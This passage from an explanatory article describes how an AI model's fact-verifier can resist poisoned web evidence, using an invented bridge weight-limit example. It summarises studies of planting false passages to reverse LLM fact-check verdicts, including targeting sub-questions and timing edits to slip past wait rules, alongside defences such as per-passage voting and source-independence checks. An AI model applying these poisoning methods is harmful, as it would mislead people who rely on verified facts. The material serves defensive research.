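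It also helps to compare the verifier's own copy of a page with an archive copy from the same day. This would reveal the difference if, for example, the new owner of the lorry charity's domain showed archives the correct limit of 7.5 tonnes but showed the verifier 18 tonnes.

Such a comparison helped in a 2018 dispute, when the American television presenter Joy-Ann Reid said that hackers had added offensive posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. Reporters then found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and on archive.today. Rosenthal points out that the Library of Congress stores its copies with different technology, and that archive.today also captures pages differently, so somebody would have had to compromise all three to plant the posts. Matching copies are good evidence that nobody altered an archive,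 but they can't show who wrote a post.

### A hash check on 3.3 million images

A verifier that keeps its own hashes can detect a changed copy without trusting the archive's operator, but it also flags harmless edits.

Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens in CC-3M, one of the image collections they had checked for expired domains. They had the original files from a 2018 download, and in 2023 they downloaded from the same addresses again. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had matching hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images that were still available.

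Most of the rejected images were presumably harmless, since the researchers had searched this collection for real attacks and found almost nothing suspicious. Websites often resize images or save them in another format.

A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it is designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly. It would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that still matches. Text has a simpler version of this problem, because a program that measures how similar two pages are would score a notice with a limit of 18 tonnes as almost identical to one with a limit of 7.5 tonnes.

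A published hash is also useless if nobody checks it. Two older collections of face images, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts that Carlini and colleagues examined for each collection could check them. LAION-5B, a much larger collection, had published hashes of each image's address and caption, which would still match if somebody replaced the image. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six collections released hashes of the images themselves. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program.

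### Hashing the passage instead of the page

Pages of text change at least as easily. The council's website may show today's date, a cookie notice or a list of recent news on every page, and any of these can change the hash overnight. The verifier can reduce the false alarms by also hashing the passage it relied on:

1. It saves the file as received and hashes it.
2. It extracts the sentence with the weight limit, along with the heading above it, the date of the notice and the sentences on either side.
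3. It standardises spaces and line breaks but leaves words, digits and punctuation alone. (Removing punctuation would turn 7.5 into 75.)
4. It hashes the result.

On a later visit, the verifier compares both hashes with the saved ones. If the file matches, nothing has changed. If only the passage matches, the change is elsewhere on the page and the verdict can usually stand. If the passage has changed or disappeared, the verifier reopens the verdict.

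Hashing the passage works less well when a change elsewhere on the page affects it. The council might leave the list of limits untouched but add "These limits no longer apply" at the top of the page. The passage hash would still match. When the file has changed but the passage hasn't, a language model can compare the old and new pages and look for wording that withdraws or qualifies the passage. This takes more computation than comparing hashes, but the verifier needs to do it only for pages that have changed.

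The extraction program can also cause false alarms. After an update, it may extract slightly different text from the same file, so hundreds of passages could appear to change in one night. Because the verifier saved the original files, it can run the updated program on them and check whether the differences disappear.

### Reading only a revision that has stood for a day

Pinning doesn't help the verifier choose a good version. On Wikipedia, the verifier can avoid very recent false edits by reading the newest revision that has stood unchanged for at least a chosen time, W. A revision stands from when it is saved until the next edit, or until now if it is the current version.

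Suppose W is 24 hours and the invented article on Mill Lane bridge has these revisions:

| Revision | Saved | Weight limit given |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March, 09:00 | 7.5 tonnes |
| B, by an attacker | 10 June, 14:00 | 18 tonnes |
| C, by an editor who noticed | 10 June, 16:30 | 7.5 tonnes |

If the verifier checks the article at 15:00 on 10 June, revision B has been live for only an hour, so the verifier skips it and reads revision A, which gives the correct limit.

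Reading the page as it was 24 hours ago would be a mistake, even if it seems simpler, because the verifier could retrieve text that has since been corrected. At 15:00 on 11 June, it would retrieve B, which an editor had corrected 22 and a half hours earlier. An attacker who also proposes the entry could make the edit, let somebody revert it and submit the claim a day after the edit. Under the standing-time rule, B never qualifies because it lasted only two and a half hours.

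Based on the reversion times Carlini and colleagues measured, a one-day wait would avoid about nine in ten of the edits that editors eventually revert. It would give a single article much the same protection as a delayed snapshot would give the whole encyclopedia. The wait is less effective against plausible errors. Many of the false statements that Magnus planted were still there after two days, and Stoner's claim about a card-game championship, if it stood as long as he says, would have outlasted any wait a verifier could reasonably use.

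The rule also works badly on busy articles. If people edit a page every few hours, the latest revision that stood for a day may be weeks old. An attacker could cause this by making trivial edits less than 24 hours apart, which would keep the verifier on an old version while the edits continued. Applying the wait to each sentence instead of the whole page works better. The verifier reads the current article but accepts a sentence only if every revision from the past 24 hours contained it, so edits elsewhere on the page don't matter. An attacker can still delete a true sentence for a minute to restart its wait, but this makes the verifier abstain instead of accepting something false.

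The main drawback is the delay in picking up recent events. Suppose engineers close the bridge at noon on Monday and an editor updates the article an hour later. Until 13:00 on Tuesday, the rule still selects a version in which the bridge is open. The rule delays corrections to old errors by the same amount of time.

The verifier can avoid the worst of this by also reading the newest version and abstaining if the two versions disagree about the claim. Once an editor added news of the closure, the verifier would stop confirming that the bridge is open. But anyone can also block a verdict for a day by editing the article. An unnecessary "not verified" is reasonable for a bridge that lorries might cross, and the verifier can check the council's live notice in the meantime.

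### What to keep with each verdict

Even a careful check can rely on a reference that later turns out to be wrong. Suppose the council mistypes the bridge's limit as 17.5 tonnes, the verifier accepts an entry with that figure, and the council corrects the notice a month later. To find and repair the damage, the verifier needs a record like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and the verdict | "Mill Lane bridge carries vehicles of up to 17.5 tonnes": supported |
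| Why this reference could settle it | The council sets the legal limit |
| Time of the check | 4 August 2026, 10:12 |
| Address requested and final address | The highways notice, with no redirect |
| Version read | The verifier's saved file and a link to a public archive's copy |
| Passage relied on | The sentence with the limit, its heading, the notice's date and the neighbouring sentences |
| Hashes | One for the file and one for the passage |
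| Rules and programs used | The versions of the allowlist, extraction program and language model |
| Where the result went | The stored entry, and any other entries based on it |

For a Wikipedia article, the operator would save the revision number as the version, along with the text. If copyright prevents the operator from keeping whole pages, the passage and the two hashes are still enough to detect a change, but nobody can later run a new extraction program on the original file.

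When the council corrects the notice on 2 September, the verifier can proceed as follows:

1. Its nightly check finds that the passage hash no longer matches.
2. It looks up every verdict that relied on the passage, since several entries may have used it.
3. It marks those entries as under review, and the assistant stops repeating them.
4. It checks each claim again and saves a new record that links to the old one.
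5. It corrects or removes any entry that fails, along with other entries based on it. If the assistant keeps a log of its answers, it can also warn drivers who received the wrong limit.

The verifier should never overwrite the old record, because a notice can change for different reasons. If the council made a typing error, every answer since 4 August was wrong. If engineers lowered the limit on 2 September after an inspection, the earlier answers were right when the assistant gave them. If it isn't clear from the new page which happened, somebody has to ask the council before deciding whether to warn drivers.

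The verifier also needs to record claims that it rejects or marks "not verified." If it rejects a true claim because of a poisoned page, it can use the record to find the claim and recheck it when somebody corrects the page.

The records also need protection. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* describes a 2017 demonstration in which a private archive saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July, and by October the archive's copy had different content. A person who can edit both a saved page and its stored hash can make the two match again. To detect this, the verifier can compute one hash covering all of a day's records and send it to another organisation, which stores it with the date. If anyone later changes one of those records, the recomputed hash will no longer match the one stored by the other organisation.

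## Requiring agreement between independent references

A verifier can keep perfect records of a false page. If it also has to find the same information on a second site, an attacker who changes the weight limit for Mill Lane bridge on one site has to change it on another too. But most verifiers already read several pages for each claim, and two laboratory studies found that they often rely on the false pages even when they are also given true ones.

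### When true and false evidence arrive together

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to verify 100 claims each from FEVER and three other collections about health, science and climate. They recorded the model's verdict on clean evidence, then added one to five false passages per claim. They counted an attack as successful only if it reversed the verdict from supported to refuted or the other way round. A switch to "not enough information" counted as a failure.

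Here are the shares of verdicts that reversed for two of the 11 models, when the model read ten passages per claim:

| Collection | GPT-4o, one false passage | GPT-4o, five false passages | Llama 3.3 70B, one false passage | Llama 3.3 70B, five false passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general) | 44% | 63% | 58% | 73% |
| HealthVer (health) | 21% | 59% | 43% | 76% |
| SciFact (science) | 48% | 82% | 54% | 85% |
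| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 40% | 67% | 57% | 76% |

A single false passage among ten reversed between 21% and 48% of GPT-4o's verdicts. Some of the nine genuine passages may not have addressed the claim, so the false one may not always have been outnumbered nine to one. The models also received only text, without the publisher or date that might have made a passage look doubtful.

The study's best-known figure is an average success rate of 86%, with false passages making up less than one in a million of the collection. That average seems to come from tests in which the model read only five passages, all of which could be false. When the model read five false and five genuine passages, the attack succeeded 65–80% of the time, depending on the type of model. The one-in-a-million figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because it describes the whole collection. False passages made up as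 much as half of what the model read in the ten-passage tests, and as much as all of it in the five-passage tests.

He et al. attacked three complete verifiers: InFact, DEFAME and a simple program that searches for the claim as worded. They tested each system on 265 to 274 AVeriTeC claims that it had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim came with about 823 saved pieces of evidence, so adding 1% meant about eight false ones.

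| System | False share of the evidence it retrieved, after adding 1% | Verdicts reversed, after adding 1% | Any wrong verdict, after adding 1% | Verdicts reversed, after adding 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 65% | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| InFact | 25% | 46% | 65% | 60% |
| Simple program | 68% | 43% | 68% | 66% |

InFact is the most worrying case because the attack reversed nearly half of its verdicts even though three-quarters of what it retrieved was genuine. InFact looks for evidence on each sub-question separately, so a few false items may be enough to reverse a verdict if they answer the sub-questions that decide it.

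Splitting a claim into parts had helped against an older attack. When 8% of the evidence was false, that attack reversed 57% of the simple program's verdicts but only 42% of DEFAME's and 45% of InFact's. The newer attack targets the likely sub-questions with false answers, which removes most of this advantage.

### Is the attacker's access realistic?

Both studies assume that the attacker can add text to the collection the verifier searches but can't see inside its search program or language model. He et al. also let the attacker read the verifier's explanation of its original verdict. Neither study required anyone to get a page indexed or past a moderator.

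Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *DECEIVE-AFC* that attackers rarely have this kind of control over evidence when a verifier searches the open web. They consider it more realistic to attack through the wording of the claim, which any user controls, and their attack cut a verifier's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

The objection is sound for a claim that hundreds of established pages discuss, because eight new pages would probably not reach the top of the results. It is much weaker for obscure claims, since search tools picked up ordinary pages within days or weeks of researchers publishing them in the earlier field experiments on thinly covered topics. The percentages in the two tables therefore estimate what happens once false text has reached the verifier. An attacker's overall chance of success is lower, depending on how often the text fails to reach it.

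### One passage, one answer

The verifiers in these studies let the model read true and false passages together, so one persuasive passage could change how it understood the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a method called RobustRAG that keeps passages apart:

1. The program retrieves a set of passages, normally ten.
2. It gives the language model one passage at a time and asks the question afresh. If a passage doesn't help, the model answers "I don't know".
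3. It combines the separate answers, so each passage can influence only one of them.

When the possible answers are fixed, as with "supported" and "refuted", the program takes a vote. Free text is harder because "7.5 tonnes" and "the limit is seven and a half" are the same answer in different words. So the program extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the model's word-by-word predictions from the separate passages.

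The vote allows a simple guarantee. Let v₁ be the number of genuine passages that support the leading answer, v₂ the number that support the runner-up, and k′ the number of false passages. The attacker can't change the result if:

v₁ − v₂ > k′

Suppose an attacker pushes one false passage into the top ten, leaving nine genuine ones. If six of the nine give a limit of 7.5 tonnes, one gives an outdated 10 and two don't mention a limit, 7.5 tonnes leads by five passages, and no single false passage can overturn that lead, however well written it is. But if only the council's notice gives a limit, the lead is one, so one false passage produces a tie and the guarantee doesn't apply.

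### What the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues tested how often the guarantee holds when one passage in ten is false. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, a version using Llama 2 was guaranteed to answer 69% correctly, whatever the false passage contained. With no attack, the defense lowered its accuracy only from 79% to 78%. When similar questions required short free-text answers, a version using Mistral 7B was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly, and the defense raised its accuracy with no attack from 69% to 71%.

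The worst loss on any question-answering test was 7 percentage points. The loss was larger for written biographies, whose quality score with Mistral fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version. The method also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as reading all passages together. A verifier mostly needs a short verdict, so it would probably lose little accuracy.

The percentages come from about 100 test questions per collection, and the researchers could calculate them only because they had clean passages and knew the correct answers. A verifier checking a new claim has neither, and it can't determine whether the guarantee holds for that claim because some of its passages may already be false.

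The method must also assume a limit on the number of false passages. The guarantee shrinks as that number grows and disappears when half the passages are false. Schlichtkrull points out that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, so a search that finds one may well find several.

The keyword version has a further problem when few passages answer the question. Under its default settings for short answers, it keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers if that is fewer. If only five of the ten passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one, so a single false passage can keep "18 tonnes" on the list. The model may still choose 7.5, but the keyword count no longer filters out the false answer.

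Wu and colleagues tested passage-by-passage voting as a defence against their own attack. It often made things worse, and it substantially increased reversed verdicts on the science claims. A likely reason is that genuine scientific passages often bear on a claim only indirectly, so many of them count as abstentions, while every planted passage directly supports or contradicts the claim. Grouping passages by content and then judging each group worked better but didn't stop the attack.

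### Newer ways of combining passages

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, which Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to avoid in *ReliabilityRAG*. Their program also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses a second model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. The language model then reads the chosen passages in full.

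This recovers most of the lost quality. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the method scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81 for a program with no defence. On news questions it answered 76% correctly, compared with 71% for RobustRAG and 77% for the undefended program. It also generally did better than RobustRAG under attack, although the main tests used hidden instructions. Shen and colleagues report similar trends with false statements.

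The guarantee holds when up to a fifth of the passages are false, provided that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction and the search returns enough passages. If the second model never made a mistake, the method would tolerate any share of false passages below half.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to use less computing time than RobustRAG, which runs the language model once for every passage or group of passages. It converts passages into numerical representations of their meaning, forms every possible group of a given size, and looks for a group whose representation lies close to more than half of the others. The language model receives a weighted average of that group. On one set of questions, with 20% of the retrieved passages false, the program answered 71% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

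The method works only if more than half of the groups contain no false passage. For K passages, of which ε are false, and groups of size n, this means:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two false passages, 28 pairs are clean, which is more than half. With three, only 21 are clean, and the condition fails. The guarantee limits how far the combined meaning can shift, but doesn't ensure that the answer is right. By this measure, "the limit is 18 tonnes" and "the limit is 7.5 tonnes" are so similar in meaning that a small shift could be enough to change the answer from one to the other.

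These methods all count passages without checking where they came from. If three pages give 18 tonnes because all three copied one forum post, and only the council's notice gives 7.5, the largest set without contradictions is the three false pages.

### Two out of three

A quorum counts independent references instead. Suppose a verifier has three, and accepts a claim when at least two support it. Let p be the chance that an attacker or an accident has made any one of them support a particular false claim. If the three chances are independent, the false claim passes with probability:

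3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.05, this is 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 1 in 140. The first term covers the three ways exactly two references can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong.

Now suppose two of the references take their information from the same database. One change to the database makes both of them wrong, and they form a quorum by themselves, so the third reference no longer matters. Although the verifier still appears to require two sources, the false claim passes with probability 0.05, the same as if it relied on a single source.

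A quorum also rejects true claims that too few references mention. If each of three independent references covers a true claim with probability 0.6, a verifier that requires two of them to agree accepts 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8% of true claims. If it required only one, it would accept 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%.

| Rule | False claim passes | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three independent references | 14.3% | 93.6% |
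| Two of three independent references | 0.725% | 64.8% |
| Two of three, when two secretly share an origin | 5% | 60% |
| The same three, with the pair counted as one and both remaining origins required | 0.25% | 36% |

When the verifier detects the shared origin, it is much safer but accepts barely a third of true claims. The remedy is to find another independent reference, because lowering the quorum to one would let a false claim pass in almost 10% of cases.

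### Why targeting defeats the calculation

It's fair to assume that typing errors in different references are independent. If a clerk mistypes a weight limit on the council's website, a newspaper is no more likely to print the same wrong figure. Errors planted by an attacker aren't independent, because someone who wants drivers to believe in an 18-tonne limit will keep altering references until enough of them agree.

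The effect is easy to underestimate because it needn't change how often each reference is wrong. Suppose attackers target only one false claim in 16, and succeed with each reference 80% of the time. Averaged over all false claims, each reference is wrong with probability 0.8/16 = 0.05, as before. But for a targeted claim, at least two of the three references are wrong with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. So 0.896/16 = 5.6% of all false claims get through, almost eight times the 0.725% expected if the references' errors were independent.

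Attacks could plausibly have a high success rate when all three references have the same weakness, because someone who can post on one forum can post on three. The references should be ones that an attacker would have to reach in different ways, such as a page that only council staff can edit, a printed newspaper in a library, and last year's copy of an official register. An attacker who stole a council password could then change the page but not the newspaper.

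Several verifiers don't form a quorum either if they all search the same index. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three AI agents that share a model type, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages would appear to. It also finds that models adopt an error more readily when it matches an answer they were already likely to give. Two copies of one model may therefore accept the same false page for the same reason.

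### Following citations back

To tell whether two references share an origin, a verifier can start by following their citations back to pages that report something first-hand. It then counts those pages instead of the ones it started with. If a haulage blog and a local news site cite the same press release about Mill Lane bridge, they count as one source. The same tracing would have exposed the press release behind the invented card-game champion.

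Many pages cite nothing, and journalists often learn a fact by telephone. A cited source may also lack the fact, because people add footnotes for show. If the citations don't lead to a first-hand source, the verifier hasn't shown that two pages are independent, because they may have a connection it didn't find.

Research papers need a similar check. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts medical evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of patients. A follow-up report or a new analysis of the same patients doesn't qualify, even if it has its own title and catalogue number. A verifier can often compare trial registration numbers, but older papers may not list one.

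### Owners and dates

Common ownership is another sign that sources are not independent. A shared publisher, advertising account or server could reveal that 20 apparently local news sites belong to one company. The verifier should then count them as one source unless it finds separate reporting, such as two journalists who each visited the bridge.

Ownership doesn't reliably show whether two sources are independent. Two newspapers in one group may investigate a story separately, while two rivals may reprint the same press release without checking it. Unrelated small sites often share a server because they use the same cheap host, and an attacker can hide common ownership by buying each domain under a different name.

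The order in which pages appeared helps show which page could have copied which. If the forum post about 18 tonnes appeared on Monday, a blog repeated the figure on Tuesday and a news site repeated it on Wednesday, the forum post is the most likely origin. If the news site published first, it can't have copied the other two. These dates should come from a web archive or the verifier's own records, not from the pages themselves.

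However, a later report may be independent, since a reporter might read the forum post and then photograph the sign. The earliest page the verifier finds may also be a copy of a deleted page. When two pages appear within minutes of each other, their order is weak evidence of whether one copied the other, because an attacker can publish both at once.

### Shared mistakes

Two accurate lists of bridge weight limits will agree because each bridge has only one correct limit. But a limit can be wrong in many ways, so two lists with the same mistakes probably have a common source. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a statistical test for copying.

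In a simplified version, each source gets a fact wrong with probability e, there are n equally likely wrong values, and a copier takes a given value from the other source with probability c. The test compares how likely an observation is if one source copies the other with how likely it is if they work independently:

- For the same correct value, the ratio is c/(1 − e) + (1 − c).
- For the same wrong value, it is c × n/e + (1 − c).
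- For two different values, it is 1 − c.

With e = 0.1, n = 10 and c = 0.8, agreement on a correct value is only 1.09 times as likely under copying, so it is almost no evidence of copying. Agreement on a wrong value is about 80 times as likely, and two shared errors multiply the odds of copying by more than 6,000. A disagreement multiplies those odds by 0.2.

A verifier could apply the test to two lorry websites by comparing the weight limits they list for 50 bridges with the councils' notices. If both sites give 12 tonnes for a bridge with a 10-tonne limit, and both misspell the same village, they probably share a source, so their agreement about Mill Lane is weak evidence.

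The test requires many facts that both sources cover, so it can't assess a new website with one page about one bridge. It also requires knowing which values are wrong. Without official notices, the program has to estimate the correct values from the same sources that may have copied each other, and its estimates can be wrong if most of those sources copied the same error. Some errors are also more likely than others. Two people who independently misread 7.5 may both write 75, so the factor of 80 is too high for such obvious slips. An attacker who knows about the test can give each fake site different harmless mistakes to make the sites look independent.

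### Copies rewritten by a language model

Copying is also getting harder to spot from the text alone. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a program that measured how similar two articles were detected none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. A better method checked whether the second article added any new names or quotations. It detected most rewrites by one small model and reduced the share of false stories that the judging model accepted from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test.

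An attacker can weaken this check by inventing a new quotation for every copy. The method also recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that people had derived from the same source. A single missed copy can look like a second source. If the program has a 90% chance of recognising each copy, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

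Coordinated sites are even harder to detect when they don't copy each other. If one attacker gives two sites different articles about the 18-tonne limit, neither article is based on the other, so the study's copy detectors have no copying to find.

Once a verifier has identified a group of articles with a common origin, it can keep one and ignore the rest. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes this remedy among several others. Ordinary program code should do this before the evidence reaches the language model. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that one small model ignored both an instruction about common sources and a table that listed them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a note that several reports had one source helped when it was correct, but a mistaken note made the model reject true news as well.

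The verifier also has to check where each reference came from instead of relying on its stated origin. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a stated origin changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when nothing confirmed that origin. If an attacker writes "according to an independent engineering survey" in a forum post, the verifier may therefore count the survey as a second source just because the post mentions it.

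### What a second reference can add to an official notice

The council sets the legal limit on Mill Lane bridge, so every genuine page about it ultimately gets its figure from the council. Comparing the newspaper, the sign and the map can therefore show whether somebody has tampered with one copy of the council's decision, but not whether the council chose a sensible limit.

For claims like this, the verifier needs only a second copy that a different person or organisation controls, not a second authority. The council's live notice and a scan of the signed traffic order in a county archive would be enough, provided no single employee can change both. A newspaper report based on the live notice wouldn't help if the reporter read the notice after an intruder had altered it.

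Other claims have no authority that can settle them. Suppose somebody proposes the entry "The lorry park near Mill Lane floods most winters." The verifier can require two independent sources, such as a newspaper's reports over several years and readings from a nearby river gauge. An attacker would then have to falsify both.

### A rule for reaching a verdict

Schlichtkrull argues that assistants need defined behaviour for cases in which evidence is missing or contradictory. A verifier could prepare the evidence like this:

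1. Remove pages that don't address the specific point, and pages that the allowlist doesn't accept.
2. Put pages with a known common origin into one group.
3. Put all pages whose origin is unclear into one further group, so that together they count at most once. Pages that the proposer supplied belong there too, unless someone has established where they came from.
4. Check whether any remaining reference has the authority to settle this kind of claim.

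The verdict then depends on what is left:

| What the verifier finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An authority supports the claim, and a separately controlled copy agrees | Accept |
| An authority supports the claim, but there is no second copy | Accept if a mistake would be harmless. Otherwise return "not verified" and look for a copy |
| An authority contradicts the claim | Reject, unless another copy of the authority's decision disagrees |
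| No authority could settle the claim, and two independent origins agree with no credible objection | Accept or reject, according to what they support |
| An authority could settle the claim, but the verifier can't find its decision | Return "not verified", however many other pages agree |
| There is only one origin, or its independence from the others is unclear | Return "not verified: single source". Store harmless facts only with the source named |
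| Credible references conflict | Return "not verified: conflict" |
| Nothing addresses the point | Return "not verified: no evidence" |

When no authority exists, the rule treats support and contradiction alike. If one objection were enough to reject a claim, an attacker could remove true entries by posting a single false page. One objection from an accepted reference can still block a verdict, but forum posts can't because the verifier has already removed them.

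For the bridge, a single council notice of a 7.5-tonne limit is enough to reject the 18-tonne entry, but accepting that entry takes more than one notice of 18 tonnes, because overstating the limit is more dangerous than understating it.

Suppose the 18-tonne proposal arrives with three supporting pages: a post on the council's forum, a new haulage website and a local news article. The verifier removes the forum post. The news article cites the haulage website, so the two form one group. A notice from an authority could settle the limit, but the search finds none. The verdict is "not verified", even though three pages supported the proposal and the search found none against it.

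### When a person should decide

A person should take over when two authoritative references conflict and the answer matters. If the council's notice gives a limit of 7.5 tonnes and a newer traffic order gives 18, the order may have replaced the notice, or it may be a forgery. A language model asked to choose would be guessing, but its answer would sound confident. Until a person resolves the conflict, the assistant should not present either figure as settled, and it can tell drivers to follow the sign.

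Three other situations justify a person's time: a proposal to replace an existing entry with a more dangerous value, a cluster of new pages that appeared just before a proposal, and a claim that people keep proposing after the verifier has declined it. Such repeated proposals may come from an attacker or from local drivers who know something missing from the references.

The reviewer has to do something the verifier couldn't. Rereading the same three pages adds little, since a well-written false page can deceive a person too. For Mill Lane bridge, the reviewer can ring the council on a number from an old letter or printed directory, not from the page being checked, or ask someone to photograph the sign. The verifier should store the answer with the reviewer's name and the date, and count it as one origin, because the reviewer can also be mistaken.

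People can review only a small share of proposals. If an assistant receives 2,000 a week and sends 3% to reviewers, they get 60 cases, which take 15 hours at 15 minutes each. An attacker could submit hundreds of conflicting claims to use up that time. The assistant should therefore limit how many cases one account can send to reviewers and sort the queue by possible harm, so that reviewers check a weight limit before a café's opening hours. Cases that nobody reviews stay "not verified".
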